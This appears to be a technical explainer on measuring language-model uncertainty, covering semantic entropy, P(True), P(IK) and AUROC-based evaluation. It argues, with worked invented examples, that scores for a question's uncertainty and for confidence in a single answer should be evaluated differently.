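# Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer: what evaluations of language-model uncertainty should score

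## How a language model's uncertainty is measured and tested

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns a number to a model's output to indicate how likely the output is to be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by style. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest use of such a number in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. A system computes a confidence score for a response and returns the response if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it returns "I do not know".

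Many methods estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced one such method, semantic entropy, which later work still uses as a baseline. It is simple enough to compute by hand once the reader knows where the different answers come from.

### A distribution over answers

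A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The system picks one token and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.9, the two-token answer has probability 0.54. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over every possible answer to a question. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against reading too much into this distribution, because a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

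Getting an answer from a model requires a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token at each step, and the text it produces is the greedy answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. Repeating the process from the start gives a different sampled answer each time, unless the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

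Temperature, written T, changes the probabilities before a token is sampled. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model is continuing "The capital of Australia is" and gives probability to only three tokens: Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their total, 0.46, gives the second row below.

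| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

At T = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged. As T falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows, the tokens approach equal probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) report in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that lower temperatures improve the quality of text but reduce its diversity, while sampling from the unaltered distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave incoherent passages. They attributed the incoherence to the long tail of tokens that are each very improbable but together have a substantial chance of being sampled. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total,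 such as 0.9.

### Entropy, and why wording gets in the way

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Each outcome with probability p contributes −p ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 if one outcome has all the probability. It is highest when all n outcomes are equally likely, where it equals ln n. This is 0.69 for a fair coin and 2.30 for ten equally likely answers.

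Entropy calculated over the text of answers counts differences in wording as uncertainty, even when the meaning is the same. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" and a model that gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94, the same as "Paris", "Rome" and "London" would have with those probabilities. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing, leaves one meaning at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

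The method first sorts the answers into meaning clusters, which are groups of answers that make the same claim. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each logically implies the other, a test called two-way entailment. The comparison must include the question, because an answer like "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to something. Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa-large, a much smaller language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster when none matches.

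The sorting is fairly reliable on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases from each of two datasets. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of the time on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. At a temperature of 1.5, where many of the answers were nonsense assembled from words in the passage, accuracy dropped to 61%. Some cases have no clearly correct sorting. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure put them in different clusters and so rated the question as uncertain, although the answers did not conflict.

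Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Grouping answers by meaning shows that it can also miss the most probable meaning. Suppose a model's first token is "Sydney" with probability 0.35, "Canberra" with 0.30, "It" with 0.20 and "The" with 0.15, and that the last two always lead to sentences naming Canberra. The greedy answer is Sydney, but 65% of sampled answers will mean Canberra.

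### Semantic entropy for ten samples

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and follow the three steps of Kuhn and colleagues, with invented answers.

1. **Sample.** Ten draws from the model give "Canberra" three times, "It is Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once.
2. **Cluster.** In the context of the question, the three wordings that name Canberra imply one another, and so do the two that name Sydney. That leaves three meaning clusters, with six, three and one answers.
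3. **Take the entropy.** The clusters have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their contributions are 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.306, 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.361 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which add up to about 0.90.

Without the second step, there would be six different strings and an entropy of 1.70. Most of the difference comes from the several ways of naming Canberra.

This calculation counts the answers in each cluster, whereas Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model assigned to them. Their method requires access to those probabilities. For models that return only text, Farquhar and colleagues proposed the counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, and found that it performed about as well.

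Published values of semantic entropy may not be comparable, because the formula changed between the 2023 and 2024 papers. The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging −ln p over the clusters, counting each once, which would give 1.34 for the Australian example. The 2024 version weights each cluster by its probability, as the hand calculation does. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that the change gave much better results and that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

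The value also depends on the sampling temperature. For the same model and question, with the token probabilities in the table above and one token per answer, the entropy is 0.59 at T = 0.5, 0.90 at T = 1 and 1.04 at T = 2.

### The usual test

A semantic entropy of 0.90 has no obvious meaning by itself, so researchers test whether high values go together with wrong answers. They usually take a set of questions with known answers, draw samples for each question, and compute the semantic entropy of those samples. They then generate one further answer to each question, the scored answer, usually by greedy decoding or something close to it, and mark it right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, drew ten samples at temperature 1 and generated the scored answer at temperature 0.1. The second temperature is the scoring temperature, which need not equal the first.

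Marking answers as right or wrong is approximate. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. This rule agreed with human judgement on 96% of the TriviaQA answers they checked and 89% of those from CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues, whose models wrote full sentences, used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the reference.

Here is the whole test on five questions, again with invented samples.

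| Question | Cluster sizes in ten samples | Semantic entropy | Greedy answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | 10 | 0.00 | Paris | right |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | 9, 1 | 0.33 | George Eliot | right |
| Largest desert on Earth? | 8, 2 | 0.50 | the Sahara | wrong |
| Capital of Australia? | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | Canberra | right |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 1859 | wrong |

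The most common summary of such a table is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a more trustworthy score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For semantic entropy, a lower score is more trustworthy. The three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the lower entropy in five of them. The exception is the pair of Canberra (0.90) and the Sahara (0.50). AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect score would have an AUROC of 1, and a score with no information about correctness would have an AUROC of 0.5, as *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) notes.

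A second summary, AUARC, is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the remaining answers as the system rejects the least trusted ones first. In the example, accuracy starts at 60%, rises to 75% after the system rejects the Suez answer, falls to 67% after Canberra, and reaches 100% after the Sahara. Farquhar and colleagues use the same idea under the name AURAC, and note that it depends more than AUROC does on the model's initial accuracy.

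The Sahara row is an example of a kind of error that semantic entropy is bound to miss. Farquhar and colleagues built their method to detect confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception, it will repeat it, so the samples will agree and the entropy will be low. The researchers don't claim that their method detects such consistent errors, but the errors still count against it in the test.

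On real data the results are well above chance. With OPT, an openly available 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Sampling temperature also affected AUROC, which was highest at a temperature of 0.5 because hotter sampling produced more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning.

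*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still uses this test, reporting AUROC and AUARC for both versions of semantic entropy on five datasets. With Gemma-7B, the counting and probability versions have AUROCs within 0.005 of each other on all five. The same results show that AUROC and AUARC can disagree. Semantic entropy has a higher AUROC on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, than on NQ, a set of real search queries (0.750 against 0.724), but a much lower AUARC (0.360 against 0.514). Lower accuracy on SQuAD before any questions are rejected would produce this pattern.

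### The mismatch between score and label

In the table of five questions, each entropy is computed from ten sampled answers, but only one answer is marked right or wrong. For the Australian question, the samples split six, three and one, so the entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the tester marks. The tester marked the greedy answer, Canberra, as right. If the tester had instead drawn the answer at temperature 1, it would have been Sydney about three times in ten, and would have been marked wrong. With the other four marks unchanged, the right answers would then have entropies of 0.00 and 0.33, and the wrong ones 0.50, 0.90 and 1.28. Every right answer would have a lower entropy than every wrong one, so AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 1.00 with the same samples and entropies.

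In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) objected early on to judging a score for the whole question by whether one response is correct. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a reply. A person who asks for the capital of Australia and reads "Sydney" wants to know whether Sydney is right, but a score of 0.90 for the whole question would be the same if the reply were "Canberra".

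## Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer

The entropy of 0.90 for the Australian question and the trustworthiness of the reply "Sydney" are different quantities. Lin and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty of a question x, written U(x), from the confidence in one answer y to that question, written C(x, y). U(x) measures how widely the model's possible answers vary, so it has the same value for every answer to x. C(x, y) measures how strongly the model supports y, so it can differ between two answers to the same question. A high C(x, y) is a reason to trust y, while a high U(x) is a reason for distrust.

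Lin and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a prediction that follows a normal distribution, the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance, σ², is a measure of U(x). For one particular prediction y, a possible measure of C(x, y) is the negative z-score:

C(x, y) = −|y − μ| / σ

This is the number of standard deviations between y and the mean, negated so that closer predictions score higher. Suppose a model's forecast of tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The variance is 4 for every prediction, but the confidence is −0.5 for a prediction of 21°C and −3 for 26°C.

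If the standard deviation were 6°C, the variance would rise to 36. The confidence in 26°C would also rise, from −3 to −1, because distant temperatures are less unusual under a wide curve. Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer can therefore increase together. However, a forecast of 20°C scores 0 under both curves, although it is more trustworthy under the narrow one. The z-score can rank predictions from one curve, but it works poorly for comparing predictions from different curves.

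Confidence in this sense predates language models. Lin and colleagues cite work on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer, going back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and its simplest confidence score is the probability of the category it predicts. If it gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, it predicts cat with a confidence of 0.7. Because this kind of classifier always picks its most probable category, each photograph has one prediction and one confidence score, and there is no need to distinguish between a score for the photograph and a score for the prediction. The distinction matters for a language model because sampling can produce several answers to the same input.

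### Entropy is average surprise

Entropy, the usual measure of U(x), is an average of surprise, which is specific to each answer. The surprise of an answer y to a question x is −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. Surprise is 0 for an answer that the model is certain to give, and it grows as the probability falls. For example, a question might have three possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

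| Answer | Share | Surprise | Share × surprise | Entropy of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.80 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Over many answers drawn from this model, the surprise would average 0.80, although no single answer has that value. *Uncertainty in Language Models* expresses entropy as this average, the expected value of −ln p over answers drawn from the model. It expresses semantic entropy the same way, but uses the probability of a whole meaning cluster instead of the probability of one text.

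The surprise of an answer is the entropy of its question plus a deviation specific to that answer. Answer A's surprise is a little under half a nat below the average, and those of B and C are 0.81 and 1.50 nats above it. These deviations cancel out when weighted by the answers' shares, so entropy includes only what the answers to a question have in common.

This also explains why U(x) and C(x, y) often agree. Surprise is never negative, so an entropy close to 0 means that nearly every sampled answer has a surprise close to 0. The distinction matters most when the model's answers to a question vary.

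Averaging turns any answer-specific score into a question-level one. Lin and colleagues compute both kinds of score from the similarity between sampled answers. The confidence in an answer is its average similarity to all the samples, and the uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average of those confidences. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the three answers in the table have confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average over the samples is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the uncertainty is 0.46. That uncertainty is not enough to recover the confidence in a particular answer, such as B.

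### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied a score of each kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when its answer is sampled at temperature 1.

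To obtain P(True), the researchers sampled an answer from the model at temperature 1. They then showed the model the question again with this proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to option A. The method needed no further training, but it needed worked examples in the prompt. Without them, P(True) was usually close to 50% and did not match how often the answers were right. With 20 examples, it matched reasonably well.

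The label in this test was whether the proposed answer was correct, which is individual accuracy. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, school mathematics problems and short computer programs. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

P(True) can take the spread of answers into account and still concern one answer. In one variant, the researchers showed the model five of its own samples before asking it to judge one of them. In the paper's example, the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?", the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the proposed answer is Monroe. If the researchers had proposed Jefferson instead, the samples would have been the same but P(True) could have been different. Showing the samples improved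 results significantly on short-answer tasks, and less on mathematics problems and programs.

P(IK) does not involve a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output to the model that gives a probability at the last token of the question. They trained this output together with the rest of the model in three steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers each training question 30 times at temperature 1.
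2. **Label.** Every right answer adds a copy of the question with the label "I know", and every wrong answer adds a copy with the label "I don't know". A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore appears 20 times with one label and 10 times with the other.
3. **Train.** The model learns to predict the label from the question. If it predicts "I know" with probability q, its penalty for this question is −20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 20/30.

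The best possible prediction is therefore the expected accuracy, the fraction of samples that are right. The AUROC test also used a label for the whole question: whether more than half of the model's samples were right. This evaluation compares a question-level score with a question-level label, which avoids the mismatch in the usual test of semantic entropy.

After training on TriviaQA, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on filling in missing words.

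In another experiment, the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The input x is therefore everything the model reads before answering, including documents and instructions.

The other experiment tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the differences are small,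 so much of P(IK) may reflect general difficulty. Strictly, U(x) should specify the model as well as the question, since two models can have different uncertainty about the same x.

P(True) and P(IK) are related in the same way as surprise and entropy. A perfect P(True) would be 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Its average over the model's samples would be expected accuracy, which a perfect P(IK) would predict. In the Australian example, where six of the ten samples named Canberra, a perfect P(True) would be 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", and a perfect P(IK) would be 0.6.

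### Spread and knowledge

Entropy and P(IK) are both properties of the question, but they measure different things. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and 74 integers in this range are composite. A model that picked uniformly at random from the range would be right about three times in four, so P(IK) should be about 0.75, even though the model may not have learned what "composite" means. Its entropy would be ln 100, or 4.61. A model that had learned what the word means and chose evenly among the right answers would have an expected accuracy of 1, but its entropy would be almost the same, at ln 74, or 4.30. Grouping answers by meaning would not lower either entropy, because 12 and 14 are different answers.

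Kadavath and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested whether the entropy of a model's answers, estimated from 200 samples per question, predicted which questions the model could answer. On programming problems, AUROC fell as the models got larger, because the larger models often wrote a variety of programs that all worked. They concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer. They computed entropy over the text of the programs, so some of the variety may have been in wording alone.

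### Cases that are hard to classify

For most scores, we can tell whether they measure uncertainty about the question or confidence in an answer by replacing the answer with a different one while keeping the question, the model and the samples fixed. If the score can change, it measures confidence in the answer.

The probability of the most likely answer is a question-level score, although it seems to be about an answer. In the table above, it is 0.7 even if the user receives answer B. A high value means low uncertainty. It also equals the answer-specific score of answer A, so an evaluation that scored only the most likely answer to each question could not distinguish the two kinds of score. The same applies to any rule that always selects the same answer to a question, including greedy decoding.

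The probability of the most likely answer and entropy can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose one question has a leading answer with probability 0.70 and ten others with probability 0.03 each, while a second question has two answers with probabilities 0.53 and 0.47. The first question is more uncertain by entropy (1.30 versus 0.69), even though its leading answer is more probable.

The average of P(True) over samples is also a question-level score, although each P(True) value concerns one answer. Lin and colleagues calculated this average to include P(True) among their uncertainty measures. If P(True) were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answers in the table, the average would be 0.56 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.63, and every answer would receive that same score.

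Confidence that a model states in words can be about the question or about an answer, depending on when the model states it. Kadavath and colleagues tried asking "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and training the model to reply with a percentage, which is a question-level score because the model has not yet given an answer. They saw no major gains in early experiments and used the extra output instead. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately, and take the probability of "Yes". Their main method, Internal Confidence, combines this probability across the model's layers and the question's tokens. Both are question-level scores, since neither requires the model to write an answer.

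A percentage that the model gives after its answer is answer-specific. If the model writes both in a single reply, the percentage can depend on an answer such as "Sydney" only if it comes after that answer, because each token depends only on the text before it. However, if the model writes out its reasoning first and the reasoning contains a candidate answer, a percentage that comes before the final answer may still be about that candidate.

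Even question-level scores may have different targets. Chen and colleagues treat a question as within the model's knowledge if its greedy answer is correct. They chose this rule because it is fast and reproducible, and they acknowledge that another decoding method might produce a better answer. To test P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues instead counted a model as knowing the answer if more than half of its samples were right. The model in the earlier example, whose greedy answer is Sydney but whose samples mean Canberra 65% of the time, knows the answer by Kadavath and colleagues' rule but not by Chen and colleagues' rule.

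### Common methods by kind

The table below sorts the common methods by what they use and what their score describes. Perplexity adjusts surprise for length by averaging it over an answer's tokens, and then undoes the logarithm. Semantic density measures how close an answer is in meaning to the model's other probable answers. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) designed it in *Semantic Density* to give each response its own score. Some scores rise with uncertainty and others fall, so a tester may need to reverse the sign of some before comparing them.

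| What the score uses | Question-level uncertainty, U(x) | Answer-specific confidence, C(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of answers | Entropy; probability of the most likely answer | Probability of the answer; its surprise; its perplexity |
| Meaning clusters | Semantic entropy; number of clusters | Answer share |
| Similarity between answers | Average distance between samples | Average similarity of the answer to the samples; semantic density |
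| The model's judgement of itself | Probability of "Yes, I can answer"; Internal Confidence; average P(True); percentage stated before answering | P(True); percentage stated after answering |
| Training on the model's record of right and wrong answers | P(IK) | A classifier that reads the model's internal state for the answer |

Some question-level scores have no obvious counterpart for individual responses. The question with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has 3 meaning clusters, but that count gives no reason to prefer A to C. Lin and colleagues also propose a continuous version of the count, which allows for answers that partly agree, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" as replies to a question about the city of Zeus. They note that neither version can give a response its own confidence.

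A method's name does not always show whether it measures U(x) or C(x, y). Chen and colleagues calculated perplexity in two ways for the model Qwen-14B on school mathematics problems. Perplexity over the words of the question is a form of U(x), and its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Perplexity over the words of the answer is a form of C(x, y), and its AUROC was 0.655.

### The dispute over words

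Researchers disagree on whether "uncertainty" and "confidence" should have separate meanings. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that some studies treat the two as one concept, so that low confidence in a response means high uncertainty, while others follow Lin and colleagues and reserve "uncertainty" for the whole distribution of answers.

Surveys of the field also differ on whether to separate the two terms. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) separates them, writing uncertainty as U(x) and confidence as C(x, s), where s is the generated text. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges the distinction but for simplicity treats the terms as mostly interchangeable, and adds that much of the field does the same. Xia and colleagues use "confidence" for both quantities. Each response has its own confidence,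 and the input has an "overall confidence", such as 1/σ² for a normal distribution. This is a question-level score because it is the inverse of the variance.

*Uncertainty in Language Models* draws the distinction differently. It defines a confidence measure as a score between 0 and 1 that rises with trust, and an uncertainty measure as a score that can take any value and rises with distrust. Either may depend on the answer, so the surprise of a particular answer counts as an uncertainty measure.

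The case for treating the terms as opposites is that both scores indicate how far a user should trust the output, and that a system that always gives the same answer to a question needs only one number. But if confidence were just the reverse of a question's uncertainty, it would be equal for all answers to that question. Answers A, B and C have surprises of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, so no single number for the question can represent them all. For models that sample their answers, Lin and colleagues have the better argument.

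Two surveys make the related claim that high confidence need not mean low uncertainty. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives the sound reason that confidence in one answer uses that answer's probability, whereas uncertainty also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024) supports the claim partly by noting that models can be highly confident and wrong. This is a different problem, which affects both confidence and uncertainty scores, as in the Sahara case.

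Loose terms have led to at least one error. Qiu and Miikkulainen write that Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict P(True), but it predicted P(IK). A reader of that description would think the output scored individual answers, although it received none.

Chen and colleagues "pragmatically treat uncertainty and confidence as antonyms" because a method that runs before the model has written anything cannot list all the possible answers. Before doing so, they explain the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?". Measuring uncertainty requires the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible answer, while the probability of "Paris" alone indicates confidence in that answer.

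Their own distinction, between query-level uncertainty, U(x), and answer-level uncertainty, U(x, y), in practice separates methods that run before the model generates text from those that run afterwards. They classify semantic entropy as answer-level because it needs generated samples, although it gives every answer to a question the same value.

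## What each choice of scored answer rewards

The objection to judging a question-level score by the correctness of one answer has four steps.

1. A question-level score depends only on the question x and the model.
2. The label records whether a particular answer y is right, so it depends on both x and y.
3. Two answers to the same question can have different labels, but a question-level score gives them the same value.
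4. The test therefore measures how well the score predicts something it does not describe.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows the mismatch in its notation. The uncertainty estimate, u(x, w), depends on the input x and the model's parameters w, but the risk it should track, r(x, y′), depends on the input and the generated answer y′. Ielanskyi and colleagues accept this set-up as standard and direct their criticism at unreliable marking, whereas Lin and colleagues call the set-up itself "problematic".

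Tests that score the greedy answer have a good defense against this argument. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so a given model always produces the same greedy answer, g(x), to the same question. Whether g(x) is right is therefore also a property of the question. Step 3 is still true of answers in general, but a greedy test never includes two answers to the same question. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) states that it aims to quantify the uncertainty of greedy answers, and it uses additional samples only to compute the score.

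This reply justifies the test, but not any particular score. The number of words in a question is also a property of the question, but there is little reason to expect it to predict errors well. The remaining dispute is over which function of the model's answer distribution best predicts whether the greedy answer is right. Candidates include entropy, the number of meaning clusters, and the share of the largest cluster. Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy had a higher AUROC than the number of clusters, especially on CoQA. The reply doesn't apply if the tester draws the scored answer at random, because the label can then change while the question stays the same.

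### The best possible score under simple assumptions

Two assumptions are enough to derive the best score for each choice of scored answer. Exactly one meaning is right, and each meaning's chance of being right equals its share of the model's answers. Over many questions, meanings with a share of 0.6 would then be right 60% of the time. The shares for one question are p₁, p₂ and so on, and they add up to 1.

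AUROC rewards a score for ranking answers by their chance of being right. Suppose the answers to two different questions have chances a and b of being right, where a is larger. The probability that only the first answer is right is a(1 − b), and the probability that only the second is right is b(1 − a). The first probability is larger by a − b, so scoring the first answer higher orders more pairs correctly. The best score is therefore the chance that the scored answer is right, given whatever information the score may use.

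If the scored answer is the greedy one and it belongs to the largest cluster, its chance of being right is that cluster's share, max pᵢ, whatever the other shares are. If the greedy answer belongs to a smaller cluster, as Sydney did in the earlier example where 65% of samples meant Canberra, the best score is that smaller cluster's share. Either score is still question-level because the question determines the greedy answer.

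If the scored answer is one sample at temperature 1, meaning i appears with probability pᵢ and is then right with probability pᵢ. Multiplying these and adding over all meanings gives the best question-level score:

p₁² + p₂² + … = Σ pᵢ²

This sum is also the probability that two independent samples agree, so 1 minus the sum is the uncertainty that Lin and colleagues compute from all-or-nothing similarities.

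If the score may depend on the answer, the best score for an answer with meaning i is that meaning's share, pᵢ, whether the tester scores every sample or a single random one. The sum of squares is best only among scores that must give all answers to a question the same value.

For the Australian question, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three choices give these results:

| Scored answer | Best score | Value for the Australian question |
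|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Largest share | 0.60 |
| One sample at temperature 1, question-level score | Sum of squared shares | 0.46 |
| Every sample, answer-specific score | The answer's own share | Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 |

Entropy is not in the table. It often ranks questions in the same order as the largest share or the sum of squares, but its ranking can differ from either.

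### Two questions that change places

The following calculation uses invented shares. Question A has two possible answers with shares of 0.5 each. Question B has a leading answer with a share of 0.6 and eight others with shares of 0.05 each.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Chance that the greedy answer is right | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance that one sample at temperature 1 is right | 0.50 | 0.38 |

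Question B has much higher entropy than question A, so entropy ranks B as more uncertain. That ranking is wrong if the tester scores greedy answers, because B's greedy answer is more likely to be right. It is correct if the tester scores samples at temperature 1, because 40% of the sampled answers to B fall in its eight small clusters, each of which is right only 5% of the time.

Between these two cases, the result depends on the scoring temperature. Suppose that temperature acts directly on the shares, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Question A's accuracy is 0.50 at every temperature. With k = 1/T, question B's accuracy is:

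(0.6 × 0.6ᵏ + 8 × 0.05 × 0.05ᵏ) / (0.6ᵏ + 8 × 0.05ᵏ)

This equals 0.50 when 12ᵏ = 36, at a temperature of about 0.69. At T = 0.5, B's accuracy is 0.57, so entropy ranks the two questions wrongly, but at T = 1 it ranks them correctly. Both cases use the same samples to compute the entropy.

In a real model, temperature acts on tokens instead of whole meanings, so the crossover could be elsewhere. In the example with Sydney as the greedy answer, applying T = 0.5 directly to the two meanings would raise Canberra's share from 0.65 to 0.78. Applying it to the tokens instead lowers the share to 0.55, because Canberra's probability is divided among three first tokens (0.30, 0.20 and 0.15) and a temperature below 1 favours the largest single token, "Sydney" at 0.35. Only measurements on real models can show how temperature affects published rankings.

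Entropy is not the ideal score for random samples either. Suppose a third question has a leading answer with a share of 0.8 and twenty others with shares of 0.01 each. Its entropy is 1.10, higher than question A's 0.69, but a sample at temperature 1 has a 64% chance of being right, compared with 50% for question A. Entropy ranks this pair wrongly whether the tester scores greedy answers or random samples, because it gives weight to rare answers that have little effect on accuracy.

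Sampling the scored answer can change which method ranks first, as well as how high the results are, because it changes the label more often for questions whose answers vary more. Ielanskyi and colleagues analysed a simpler kind of noise, in which every mark has the same chance of being reversed. By their formula, reversing 10% of marks would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. Every method's AUROC would move towards 0.5 in the same way, so the order of the methods would not change, given enough data.

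### Scoring every sample

A tester who scores every sample gets many labels for each question, and those labels may conflict. The next example, also invented, has ten samples for each of two questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Entropy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 8 | 2, both the same | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 3 | 7, all different | 1.97 | 0.3 |

Altogether there are 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which make 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Entropy orders these pairs as follows:

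- The 8 right answers to question 1 have lower entropy than the 7 wrong answers to question 2, so 56 pairs are in the correct order.
- Right and wrong answers to the same question have equal entropy, which gives 16 ties for question 1 and 21 for question 2, or 37 in total.
- The 3 right answers to question 2 have higher entropy than the 2 wrong answers to question 1, so 6 pairs are in the wrong order.

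Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (56 + 18.5)/99, or 0.75. Answer share has an AUROC of 1.0, because every right answer has a larger share (0.8 or 0.3) than every wrong one (0.2 or 0.1).

Entropy ranked question 1 ahead of question 2, which is the best order any question-level score could give, so a bad ranking of the questions does not explain why it did worse. Suppose two questions have m samples each, with r right answers to one and s to the other. Ranking the question with r right answers first orders r(m − s) pairs correctly, and ranking the other first orders s(m − r) correctly. The difference is m(r − s), so it is always better to rank the question with more right answers first. In the example, the two orders give 56 and 6 correct pairs, a difference of 10 × (8 − 3) = 50.

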